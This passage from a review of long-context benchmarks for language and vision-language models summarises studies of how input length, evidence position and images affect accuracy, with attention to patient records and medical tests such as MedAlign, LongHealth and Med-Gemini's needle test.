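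*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) extends the work on position to questions that need several pieces of evidence, each with its own position in the input. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on two text-only question sets from the RULER benchmark. One set has questions that a single passage can answer, and the other has questions that mostly need two. When the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on the single-passage questions and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the others. The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of passages needed may not fully explain the larger drop.

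In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, a study of breast cancer records, the hardest question was whether the patient had received treatment before surgery. Answering it requires a model to compare events that may be months apart. Average accuracy across all models was 62.8% on this question, against 93.7% on the easiest one. However, scattered evidence can't be the only difficulty, because some models also did badly on the percentage of tumour cells with progesterone receptors, which is a single number in a pathology report. The best model also answered the question about treatment before surgery correctly 98.7% of the time.

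### Length itself

A model can find every relevant fact in a long prompt and still do worse than it would if given only those facts. Du and colleagues showed this with short text-only problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word.

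With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. So it could find the text and still got more answers wrong. The essays might have distracted it, and Du and colleagues therefore made the filler emptier in steps:

- They replaced the essays with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell on every task, for both Llama and another small open-weight model, Mistral 7B.
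- They kept the blanks but moved the facts next to the question. Accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.
- They put the facts back at the start and masked the filler, so that attention couldn't reach it at all. Llama's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 86.1% to 66.5%, and on adding up three numbers from a list of fifty it fell from 97% to 47%.

With the mask on, the model attended to exactly the same words as in the short version. The only difference was a gap of 30,000 positions between the facts and the question. Du and colleagues connect the drop in accuracy to training, in which a model sees some distances far more often than others. Shortening the prompt restored much of the lost accuracy. When Mistral first recited the facts and then solved the arithmetic problem in a new, short prompt, its accuracy at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

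Larger commercial models mostly lost fewer points. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in arithmetic and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions, and it made no errors in adding up the three numbers. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points in arithmetic. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, a drop so much larger than the others that length alone seems unlikely to explain it. All of these models are now old, and 30,000 tokens is less than a third of the length of the median chart in the Wisconsin emergency departments.

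### Position in real patient records

In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (August 2026), Basu looked for the loss in the middle in the text of real records, using MedAlign, a set of instructions that clinicians wrote about the records of Stanford patients. Basu sorted 2,196 answers from six older models by where the evidence lay in the patient's timeline. Accuracy was highest (59.5%) for evidence 20% to 30% of the way through the timeline and lowest (37.6%) for evidence 70% to 80% of the way through.

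That 21.9-point gap comes from choosing the best and worst of ten groups, and the worst group isn't in the middle. Average accuracy was 43.2% in the middle of the timeline (30% to 70%) and 45.2% elsewhere. Basu also didn't move any evidence, so each group contained different questions. The records averaged about 78,000 tokens, more than twice what the largest of the six models could take, so a fact's place in the timeline is a poor guide to its place in the prompt.

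Basu then ran an experiment on 83 instructions that had played no part in training the selection method. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with a window of about 16,000 tokens. For the "full context" condition, Basu put the record in order of time and cut it off at 16,384 tokens. The alternative was to select text according to the question:

1. A program splits the record into one sentence per event.
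2. It breaks the question and each sentence into runs of three characters and converts them to vectors.
3. A small network gives each sentence a relevance score. Basu trained it to favour sentences that shared at least one word of four or more letters with the clinician's answer.
4. The program keeps the 20 highest-scoring sentences and the five most recent events, and gives them to the language model in order of time.

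| What the model received | Evidence in the middle (30 instructions) | Evidence near either end (53) | All 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, cut to 16,384 tokens | 6.7% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Selected sentences | 16.7% | 30.2% | 25.3% |

When the evidence was in the middle, selection gave five correct answers and full context gave two. The 95% intervals overlap widely (3% to 30% for selection and 0% to 17% for full context). The full-context condition also left out the latest events in long records, so some of the evidence wasn't in the prompt. And full context worked worse near the ends, where it should have worked better if the model had been overlooking evidence in the middle.

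The model's weakness is probably a larger part of the explanation. When Basu gave it only the sentence with the evidence and the five latest events, it was right 10.8% of the time. Basu suggests that some instructions need several events, which may well be true. But it is also hard to tell how the selection helped, because the model did about as well whether the selected sentences shared a word with the evidence (22.2%) or not (25.0%). A model judge marked the answers, and no clinician checked them.

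Basu classified 81 wrong answers that the model gave after an ordinary keyword search had selected sentences for it to read. In 64.2% of them, the model reasoned correctly about the wrong item and gave a medically plausible but false answer. Only 1.2% were refusals. This looks more like the trouble Chroma found with distractors than a problem with where the information appeared in the window.

### Accuracy by record length

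The Finnish study gave models whole text records and asked 1,664 questions about 183 patients. Dividing the questions into four groups by the length of the record gives a rough measure of usable context:

| Model | Accuracy, shortest quarter | Accuracy, longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.3% | 40.6% |
| Poro 2 70B | 92.6% | 6.2% |

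Poro 2 70B, a model adapted to Finnish, collapsed because the longest records exceeded its context window of 8,192 tokens. The small DeepSeek model had enough room for every record, but its score still fell by 20.7 points, so its usable context for these questions was shorter than its window. The scores of the two larger general models fell only slightly.

Length may not be the only cause of these declines. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* notes that the longest records came from different patients and had a different mix of questions. The questions were also fairly easy to interpret because the prompt listed the possible answers. The longest record was 26,739 tokens, so the good results don't show how well a model would handle the 280,000 tokens of notes in the lung patient's record.

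### What is different about clinical records

Researchers usually lengthen a test with essays or encyclopedia articles, which have little in common with a patient's history. Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Context Clues*, measured three of these differences in structured data, without notes or images. They trained small models on the coded histories of 2.5 million patients, with one token per clinical event, and used them to predict outcomes such as readmission within 30 days or an abnormal blood test. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

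Hospitals record the same diagnosis at visit after visit, partly for billing, and this repetition can crowd other events out of a short window. For the Mamba model with a window of about 1,000 events, the Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.0644 for the quarter of patients with the least repetitive histories to 0.0790 for the quarter with the most. With a window of about 16,000 events, it rose from 0.0605 to 0.0746.

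Irregular timing had a smaller effect. Neighbouring events in a record may be minutes or years apart, unlike the evenly spaced words in a sentence. With the short window, the score rose from 0.0693 for the quarter of patients with the most regular timing to 0.0764 for the quarter with the most irregular. With the long window, it rose from 0.0641 to 0.0723.

Later events in the coded histories were also harder to predict than earlier ones, even for a model that had all the preceding events. In ordinary text, later words tend to be easier to predict because the earlier ones give more clues. Wornow and colleagues think the records differ because illness becomes more varied and complex with age. The longer window helped Mamba on this measure too, especially towards the end of the record.

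Wornow and colleagues conclude that models with longer windows cope better with these properties. The longer window gave lower error in every group, but it didn't narrow the gap between groups. With either window, error was about 23% higher for the most repetitive histories than for the least repetitive. Some of this gap may be unrelated to how models process records, because patients with repetitive histories are probably sicker, and a Brier score tends to rise when the outcome is less rare. More context wasn't always better, as another design, Hyena, became much worse beyond about 4,000 events.

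The same properties affect language models that read clinical notes, but in a different form. Copied paragraphs become distractors when one copy is out of date, and two adjacent notes in the prompt may describe the patient before and after a transplant.

### Whether adding images can hurt

Images use up tokens and may repeat what the text already states. In *Accuracy of a Vision-Language Model on Challenging Medical Cases*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model that accepted images, to list possible diagnoses for 69 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The list included the correct diagnosis in 55 cases (80%) when the model was given only the text, but in only 40 (58%) when it was also given the images.

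The experiment can't show that the extra length was to blame. The images added new content as well as tokens, and GPT-4V may have misread some of it, particularly since Buckley and colleagues left out the captions. To test length alone, they would have had to add something of the same size with no medical content, such as blank pictures. They also excluded six cases that were too long for one prompt, where length would have mattered most.

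The other results suggest that the images changed the kind of answer the model gave. They hardly affected how often GPT-4V put the correct diagnosis first (22 cases with text alone, 21 with images), but they made the rest of its list worse, with vaguer entries such as "metastatic cancer". Buckley and colleagues suggest that the images repeated the text and diluted its important details. In their other test, which used 934 picture quizzes with much shorter texts, the model did best when it had both the image and the text.

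Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, did the reverse and added text to images. They used photographs from hospital skin consultations, some with notes from the requesting doctor. GPT-4.1 had the correct diagnosis among its top three in 24.65% of cases with the photographs alone and 38.93% with the notes added. The longer prompt gave better answers here because the notes contained information that the photographs didn't.

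The notes could also mislead the model. Even when a note suggested no diagnosis, adding it corrected 21.5% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers but made 32.8% of the answers it had got right from the photographs wrong. Overall accuracy rose only because the model had started with many more wrong answers than right ones. When the referring doctor did suggest a diagnosis, accuracy reached 46.61%, but Jiang and colleagues warn that models often relied too heavily on incomplete or wrong notes.

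## Tests of long context in multimodal models

GPT-6 Astra has a near-perfect score on MRCR, which tests only text. Images make long-context results harder to interpret, because a model that answers wrongly may have missed the right image or may have found it and misread it. The main tests that combine text and images use photographs, web pages, PDFs and chat histories. None uses patient records, so their scores predict performance on clinical work only as far as the tasks resemble it.

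### A photograph among 640

Needle tests began with text in 2023, when the developer Greg Kamradt hid sentences at different depths in long essays. Researchers liked the method because a program can easily produce thousands of test items of any length, along with the correct answers.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Needle in a Haystack*, applied the idea to pictures. Their test, MMNeedle, uses everyday photographs that come with captions:

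1. A program resizes each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and joins the photographs into square grids of 1, 4, 16 or 64.
2. The model receives either one grid or ten, along with a caption.
3. It must reply with the grid, row and column of the matching photograph, or with −1 if none matches.

In the hardest setting, the model gets ten 8 × 8 grids of photographs. If the caption is "a dog asleep on a red sofa" and the dog is in the third grid, fifth row, second column, the right answer is "3, 5, 2". A model that replies "3, 5, 4" scores for existence (it recognised that the photograph was there) and for index (it chose the right grid), but not for exact location. A random guess at the location has a 1/10 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/640, or 0.16%, chance of being right.

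GPT-4o was the strongest of the 2024 models on ten grids:

| Photographs in ten grids | Exact location by chance | GPT-4o, exact location | GPT-4o, right grid | GPT-4o, correct "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 89.4% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 81.8% | 87.2% | 34.8% |
| 160 | 0.63% | 26.9% | 45.0% | 1.3% |
| 640 | 0.16% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.2% |

These scores are now out of date, and they reflected more than long-context ability. GPT-4o found the exact location only 19.0% of the time in a single 8 × 8 grid of 64 photographs. It did far better with 40 photographs spread over ten grids, so much of the difficulty came from packing small pictures tightly together. By OpenAI's current formula, ten of the largest grids at original size would take about 49,000 tokens, or 5% of GPT-6 Astra's context window.

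Shrinking the images also affected some results. The largest grids are 2,048 pixels wide, but Claude 3 Opus accepted images only up to 1,092 pixels wide, which left about 136 pixels for each photograph. Wang and colleagues had found in preliminary work that people can't reliably recognise these photographs below 256 pixels. Claude's score of zero in this setting may therefore have had little to do with its context window.

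The last column of the table is the most worrying for clinical use. When none of the 640 photographs matched the caption, GPT-4o still gave a location 99.8% of the time. Gemini 1.0 Pro seemed much better, correctly answering "no match" 87.1% of the time, but it gave the same answer in 82% of cases where there was a match. Its high score mostly reflects a tendency to answer "no match", so the score means little unless it is read alongside the model's accuracy when a match exists.

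### Needles in illustrated documents

MMNeedle contains hardly any text apart from its instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Needle In A Multimodal Haystack*, built a test closer to ordinary reading, called MM-NIAH. They joined illustrated web pages into documents of 1,000 to 72,000 tokens, with about one image for every 2,000 tokens of text and at most 36 images. Each document contains either text needles or image needles, and there are three tasks:

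- **Retrieval.** An article about green roofs in Denver contains the sentence "The pirate's treasure contains a compass", and the model has to say what the treasure contains. For the image version, the researchers pasted a cartoon into one of the article's pictures, and the model has to pick that cartoon from four options.
- **Counting.** Up to three sentences state how many needles a little penguin counted, and the model has to list the numbers. In the image version it has to list the number of pasted cartoons in every picture.
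- **Reasoning.** The model has to combine three scattered statements, or solve a visual puzzle, such as a jigsaw, from one or two inserted images.

Retrieval and reasoning answers are marked right or wrong. Counting answers are lists of numbers, which earn partial credit for each position that matches the correct list. If the correct list is 0, 2, 0, 1 and the model writes 0, 2, 1, 1, it scores 0.75. This rule is lenient when a document has many pictures and few cartoons, because a list of zeros of the right length would match most positions. A later version of the test scores only the total.

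All the 2024 models did much worse with image needles than with text needles. On long documents, some produced gibberish and scored lower than random guessing among four options would. In the counting task, the number of entries in their lists often didn't match the number of pictures in the document. Selecting the most relevant parts of the document first helped with text needles but hardly at all with image needles.

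### The same question at five lengths

In MM-NIAH, longer documents can also come with different questions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MMLONGBENCH*, controlled for this by preparing each question at 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, counting text and images together. They tested 46 models on five kinds of task:

- needle tests, including MM-NIAH and Visual Haystack, which uses sets of photographs
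- questions about a person, place or thing in a picture, with the answer in one of many Wikipedia passages
- classifying a picture after seeing up to about 500 labelled examples
- summarizing government reports and legal documents, given as page images
- answering questions about long PDFs and slide decks, also given as page images

The needle tests were so hard that most models did poorly, which made small differences in score weak evidence of which model was better. On the Visual Haystack task with several target photographs, guessing gives 50%, and most models scored only slightly more. Even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 struggled to pass 80% with about 22 images. Most models also scored below 30 on MM-NIAH's counting task and below 40 on its reasoning task.

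Needle scores also predicted performance on the other tasks poorly. Wang and colleagues compared tests using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. MM-NIAH's counting and reasoning tasks had correlations below 0.8 with several other tasks, and Visual Haystack's were lower still. A correlation just under 0.8 is weak only by a strict standard, and some needle tests had higher ones, such as 0.93 between MM-NIAH's simple retrieval task and the Wikipedia task, which also depends on finding one passage. But no needle test correlated strongly with all the other tasks. Questions about long documents had the highest average correlation, so they are the better choice for someone who can run only one kind of test.

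The overall average can hide the effect of length. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rose from 73.5 at 8,000 tokens to 77.2 at 128,000, mostly because its summarization score rose from 32.0 to 65.3. The short versions of the summarization task cut off the end of the document and so left out material that a good summary needs. Over the same range, the model's score on the needle tests fell from 84.7 to 73.4, and its average on the four tasks other than summarization fell from 83.9 to 80.2. Even with summarization included, the average for Gemma 3 27B, a larger model in the same family as those that hospitals can run on a single GPU, fell from 60.4 to 51.2.

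In an experiment relevant to scanned records, Wang and colleagues gave models the same PDFs either as page images or as text extracted by a program. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 26.2% of the questions about plain text correctly from page images and 64.3% from extracted text. For questions that needed a figure or other visual material, it answered 34.3% correctly from page images and 19.4% from extracted text. A hospital would probably do best to send typed notes as text and use page images for charts, drawings and layouts that extraction would lose.

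### Newer scores on long documents

Models have improved a good deal since those tests. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) tested newer models on the document questions from MMLongBench. It used a model to mark the answers, which the original study did not do for these questions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. The table averages the two sets of PDF questions and leaves out the slide decks, for which GPT-5.5 has no score at 128,000 tokens.

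| Model | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open weights) | 59.4 | 56.9 |

GPT-5.5 scored well above the other models but lost more than six points when the input doubled, while the scores of both Gemini models stayed about the same. The best open-weight model was about 29 points behind GPT-5.5 at the longer length, which matters to a hospital that can't send records to an outside company. All the commercial models in the table now have successors.

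Many of the questions need evidence from only one page. Questions that need several pages make up 28% of one PDF set, 51% of the other and 13% of the slide-deck set. Only the first PDF set has many questions that the document doesn't answer (22%).

The questions also contain mistakes. Veselka (2026), in *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model*, checked the 1,091 questions in MMLongBench-Doc, the source of that first set, changing 251 and removing 16. One question about air pollution in India and Thailand came with a document about digital marketing. Another had "not answerable" as its official answer, although the document gave the figure. Some of the corrections only fixed spelling or grammar, but with this many errors, a difference of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is better.

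### Training beyond 128,000 tokens

The main purpose of the May 2026 study was to find out how to train a model for longer inputs. Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model trained for 32,000 tokens, and extended it to 128,000. They made the training questions in four steps:

1. Choose a PDF of 32 to 50 pages and cut out 8 to 15 consecutive pages.
2. Have a stronger model write a question and answer about those pages.
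3. Add a phrase such as "on pages 20–25", so that the question still has only one answer in the full document.
4. Train the small model to answer the question with the whole document in its input.

The stronger model never processes a long input, so the questions take little compute to generate and are mostly reliable. In a hand check, 97 of 100 were fully correct. Training used 5 billion tokens and about 2,900 GPU hours.

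This worked better than training the model to copy out the text of every page, which cut its score on document questions from 50.6 to 33.2. Training on a range of lengths also helped. The model scored 0.1 to 1.7 points lower when 84% of the examples had at least 100,000 tokens than when 24% did. Veselka found something similar with larger models. They scored higher on tests after training on documents of up to 104 pages than after a further stage with up to 336 pages, probably because the tests mostly used shorter documents.

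The trained model, MMProLong, then took the same document questions at lengths it had never seen in training:

| Length of input (tokens) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMProLong |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 48.9 | 55.8 |
| 256,000 | 38.1 | 55.1 |
| 512,000 | 19.5 | 52.5 |

MMProLong's score fell by only about three points when the input grew to four times its training length. But Wang and colleagues lengthened the inputs by adding randomly chosen documents, and the prompt identifies the document that the question is about, so the model can ignore nearly everything that was added. It can't do this with a 512,000-token patient record, because every note concerns the same person.

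MMProLong also improved on MM-NIAH, from an average of 20.0 to 49.4, without training on any needle tests. Training on finding facts in documents apparently carries over to finding needles. The study did not test whether training on needles would help as much with documents.

### Memory over many sessions

A patient's chart builds up over many visits, and facts in it go out of date. Of these tests, *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to such a record. It is built from simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. Each of its 789 questions comes with a history of 14 sessions and 20 images in the shortest version (32,000 tokens) and 93 sessions and 138 images in the longest (256,000 tokens). The added sessions cover related topics but don't contain the answer.

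Most of the questions are written so that they can't be answered from the text alone. If a session refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the text says only "the bridge shown in" the image. On questions with visual evidence, GPT-5.4 was correct 93.1% of the time when it received only that evidence, and 1.7% of the time when the images were missing. The table compares its accuracy on the evidence alone and on full histories.

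| Ability | Evidence only | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact from one session | 94.3% | 69.5% | 60.2% |
| Combining three to eight sessions | 100% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Comparing dates and durations | 96.9% | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| Using the latest of four updates | 75.9% | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| Refusing when the evidence is missing | not tested | 97.8% | 94.4% |

(The evidence-only column leaves out questions that text alone can answer.)

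Most of the loss had already happened at 32,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 could count and add perfectly once it had the right information, so its errors on questions spanning several sessions came mainly from failing to gather that information. Ren and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a separate check, where supplying only the required sessions restored accuracy on these questions to 90–100%.

The score for updates also suggests a risk in clinical use, because tracking a warfarin dose that changes four times is much the same problem as tracking a favourite fruit that changes four times. On updates, GPT-5.4 gave the current state less than half the time. The other leading models did little better. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.0% and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 48.6%.

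Ren and colleagues also tested seven memory agents, systems that store a condensed version of earlier sessions and search it for information. Six of them stayed within seven points of their starting score up to 256,000 tokens, but the best were correct only about 30% of the time. The agents had stored each image as a caption or in another compressed form, so details such as the number of objects were lost before the question was asked.

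### Learning from the context

A model sometimes has to use information that contradicts or goes beyond its training, such as a hospital's own dosing protocol. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 3,443 items at three levels: locating evidence, applying new facts with familiar methods, and learning a new rule or conclusion from the material supplied. The best of six models, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, scored 0.285 out of 1, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.189.

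That ranking depends heavily on two of the fourteen sets of questions. They make up almost half the items, and InternVL was far ahead on both. It scored zero on the financial reports because they exceeded its context window. GPT-5.4 scored best on three sets and tied for best on a fourth.

One of the two large sets uses 581 recent medical papers. The model reads everything before the results section and has to predict the findings. The score for each paper is

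max(0, (correct findings − unsupported findings) / findings in the paper)

so a model that gets three of five findings right and adds one unsupported claim scores 0.4. InternVL averaged 0.412 and GPT-5.4 only 0.079. The penalty for extra claims is sensible, since a model could otherwise list every plausible result. But the results themselves are missing from the prompt, so the task measures skill at guessing how a study turned out as much as it measures learning from context.

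Wei and colleagues found almost no relation between input length and score, except where an input exceeded the model's context window. However, their long and short inputs belonged to different tasks, which weakens this evidence. MemLens kept the question the same while varying the input length, and most models scored lower on longer inputs.

### What a high needle score supports

A high needle score is good evidence that the model can receive an input of that length and still match a description to an item in it. A complete breakdown like Poro 2 70B's on the longest Finnish records is therefore unlikely at that length. A low score is a stronger reason to reject a model than a high score is to accept one, because a model that can't find a cartoon in a 60,000-token document is unlikely to find the one scan that shows a fracture.

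A high score for finding one item doesn't imply that a model can combine several. GPT-4o found one photograph in a 4 × 4 grid 83.0% of the time, but both of two photographs only 57.0% of the time. Across the 34 systems in MemLens, skill at finding one fact was only weakly related to skill at combining several, whatever the length of the history.

A model's accuracy at finding a single fact also doesn't predict whether it will notice that information is missing. At 128,000 tokens of MemLens, GLM-4.6V scored 52.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.8% on finding a fact from one session. When the evidence was absent, Gemini refused to answer 96.7% of the time and GLM only 30.0%. A doctor who asked GLM about an allergy that no note mentions could easily get an invented answer.

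Needle tests also use pictures that a person recognises at a glance, whereas a five-millimetre nodule is about seven pixels wide on a typical CT slice and looks much like a blood vessel in cross-section. A model could retrieve the right slice every time and still miss the nodule.

### What medical records add

MMLongBench stops at 128,000 tokens, which would hold the median chart in the Wisconsin emergency departments but not the longest quarter of charts. Its unrelated filler is also easier to ignore than the copied paragraphs in a chart. MemLens resembles a chart more closely because its sessions are related and it includes changing facts that the simulated user tends to mention only in passing. But it doesn't imitate copying, which can make an outdated fact reappear in a chart after someone has corrected it.

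Medical images resemble each other far more than the photographs in these tests do. The invented lung patient's CT has 300 slices, and neighbouring slices are nearly identical. To judge whether a nodule has grown, a model must find the matching level in two scans taken years apart, a task that none of these tests includes. The slice thickness may differ between the scans, and the patient may be in a slightly different position.

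Records also contain doubt and disagreement. For example, a radiologist might write "possible early consolidation", a doctor might copy it into the next note as pneumonia, and the following X-ray might be clear. In a needle test the hidden sentence is true, so the model never has to decide which source to believe. The scoring also gives every miss the same weight, so overlooking a penicillin allergy, which can kill a patient, counts the same as overlooking an old phone number.

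## Tests built on long medical records

The simplest medical tests require a model to find one fact in a long text. Others use clinicians' questions and instructions about a chart, and the most demanding require evidence from several hospital stays. Nearly all these tests use only text.

### One mention in hundreds of notes

Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, adapted the needle test to real patient notes to evaluate Med-Gemini, Google's medical version of its Gemini models. The notes came from MIMIC-III, an older edition of the Boston database MIMIC-IV. They made 200 examples from the records of 44 intensive-care patients with more than 100 notes each. Each example has 200,000 to 700,000 words, or roughly 340,000 to 1.2 million tokens at the Wisconsin ratio.

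The test used needles that were already in the notes. Each was a condition, symptom or procedure for which an older program had found only one piece of evidence in the whole record. The model had to say whether the patient had really had it. A mention alone doesn't settle this, because the term may appear under family history, for example, or next to an unticked box in a template. Three physicians labelled each example, and the majority answer was yes in 121 cases and no in 79.

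In one example the condition was hypothermia, and the model worked in two steps:

1. It quoted every passage that might be relevant. One gave an oral temperature of 93.7 °F and another read "Constitutional: hypothermia".
2. It judged how strongly each quotation supported the diagnosis, then answered yes.

The model found two pieces of evidence for a condition that was supposed to have only one. The older program probably missed the temperature because that passage doesn't name the condition, so some needles may have been easier to find than intended.

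The same program was also the baseline. It uses hand-written rules to label the condition in each note, keep the high-confidence mentions, and combine them into an answer. In the table, precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right, recall is the share of true conditions the system found, and F1 combines the two.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
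| Hand-written rules | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Answering "yes" every time (calculated) | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Both systems score barely higher on F1 than a program that always says yes, though such a program would be useless to a doctor. Precision and recall are more informative. Med-Gemini raised more false alarms than the rules and missed slightly fewer conditions. It needed only one worked example, while the rules need extra engineering for each new condition.

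Saab and colleagues didn't repeat the questions with shorter records, so it isn't clear how many of the errors came from length. They also couldn't compare Med-Gemini with GPT-4, because the records were too long for GPT-4's context window.

### Medical video

The multimodal long-context tests of Med-Gemini used video and no patient notes. In one, the model had to find the part of an instructional video that answers a question. For "How to relieve calf strain with foam roller massage?", it chose 2:22 to 2:58, and the official answer was 2:22 to 3:00. The score is the overlap divided by the total time the two segments cover, here 36 seconds out of 38, or 95%.

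Over 148 questions, the average score was 43.4% from the pictures alone and 65.8% with subtitles, compared with 27.5% and 58.3% for the best earlier systems. Because subtitles raised scores so much, a good score with them partly reflects reading.

The other test used 572 clips of gallbladder operations. The model had to classify whether the surgeon had met each of three criteria for exposing the anatomy clearly enough to cut safely. It was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary video network trained for this task.

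Those clips had already been cut from the full operations. *MedHorizon* (2026) uses whole procedures, so the model has to find the evidence in footage that may look nearly the same for long stretches.

### Medical books as the haystack

*MedOdyssey* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains ten text-only question sets in English and Chinese, with inputs of 4,000 to 200,000 tokens. Its needle tests use three English clinical guidelines and the *Compendium of Materia Medica*, a classic Chinese work on medicines, instead of patient charts.

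Half of the needles were medical. One summarised a new trial of insulin delivery in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, and the model had to name the treatment that improved overnight blood sugar ("advanced hybrid closed-loop therapy"). Many of the others came from the plot of a recent video game. Fan and colleagues chose recent facts so that models would be unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

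Counting was much harder. In one version, a little star counts five penguins, notices a mistake and recounts seven. The model has to list only the corrected numbers, much as a doctor must use an amended laboratory result, not the original. The test was run on ten models at up to seven lengths in each language. GPT-4 produced one correct list in English, and no other model produced any.

The remaining tasks are closer to medical work, though not to reading a chart. In one, the model has to match "double vision" to the standard term "diplopia" in a long list of terms. Another set of 100 questions uses case histories from a Chinese medical forum. In the published example, the question is why a woman with postpartum depression was admitted, and the answer is that she had spoken little and felt anxious for a week. The prompt contains many such cases, so the model has to find the right patient,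 which it wouldn't have to do with a single patient's chart.

Scores depended heavily on how answers were marked. For the main results, an answer had to match exactly and follow a set format. A second, more lenient method accepted any reply that contained the correct text.

| Model | English needles, exact | English needles, lenient | Case histories, exact | Case histories, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
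| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 96.3% | 71% | 76% |
| Moonshot-v1 | 62.2% | 91.8% | 32% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 8.3% | 84.0% | 33% | 83% |

GPT-4o ranked first on the case histories with exact matching and fourth with lenient matching. The main results alone suggested that Claude 3 Sonnet could hardly find a needle, but it had mostly failed to follow the format. Lenient matching also has a weakness, because a reply that quotes half the record will probably contain the right words somewhere.

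Fan and colleagues gave every model the same text. They set the length limit in characters because tokenizers split text differently, and they chose a limit that suited even the least efficient tokenizer. As a result, the input labelled 128,000 tokens was only about 99,000 tokens when counted with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

### What clinicians ask

For *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023), 15 clinicians wrote 983 instructions they would want a model to carry out if it could read the chart. The researchers paired these with 276 patient records from Stanford. An instruction might be "List the treatments tried for this patient's heart failure and say why each one stopped" (an invented example). Clinicians wrote their own answers to 303 of the instructions and judged the replies of six models. Error rates ranged from 35% for GPT-4 to 68% for the weakest model.

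GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 8.3% when the researchers cut its context window from 32,000 tokens to 2,000. But even the larger window left out much of a typical record, since the records, which Basu later used, averaged about 78,000 tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that most of a record is unnecessary.

Discharge summaries are easier to test models on because each one already condenses a hospital stay. *EHRNoteQA* (2024) has questions on the summaries of 962 patients. An invented example is "Which antibiotic did the patient go home with?" The inputs are short by current standards, since a summary averages about 1,400 tokens and each question covers at most a few summaries.

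*EHRNoteQA* compared a ranking of models based on clinicians' marks with the rankings from several benchmarks. The clinicians marked the models' answers to questions that other clinicians had written. The rank correlation with the clinicians' marks was 0.78 for the paper's own benchmark, higher than for the others. The benchmark is therefore a fairly good guide to which model clinicians will rate more highly on this kind of question, but the correlation doesn't measure how often that model is wrong.

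Doctors usually ask more than one question about a patient. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) contains 967 conversations with 16,072 questions and answers that medical experts checked, and the model receives all of a patient's discharge summaries. To answer a follow-up such as "And what dose did she go home on?", the model must identify the drug from earlier in the conversation. If it named the wrong drug then, its next answer will probably be wrong too.

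*LongHealth* (2025) focuses mainly on missing information and uses 20 fictional patients. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes it, each case has 5,090 to 6,754 words, or roughly 8,500 to 11,500 tokens. *LongHealth* has 400 multiple-choice questions and three tasks. The first task gives the model the right patient's documents, and the second adds documents about other patients. The third leaves out the right patient's documents, so the correct choice is "Cannot be answered". *LongHealth* concludes that models were not accurate enough for clinical use, especially when they had to recognise that information was missing.

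Newer models do well on questions about long medical documents. In *MedBench v5* (2026), Grok 4.20 scored 94.0 out of 100 on this task, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 86.5. MedGemma 1.5, with 4 billion parameters, scored 74.7.

### Evidence from several admissions

*MedLoCoMo* (2026) covers 100 patients with an average of 29.7 hospital admissions each. The model reads invented conversations based on their records, which average 74,512 tokens per patient and reach 156,528 for the longest. The researchers made them in four steps:

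1. A program collected each admission's discharge summary, radiology reports, diagnoses, procedures and microbiology results.
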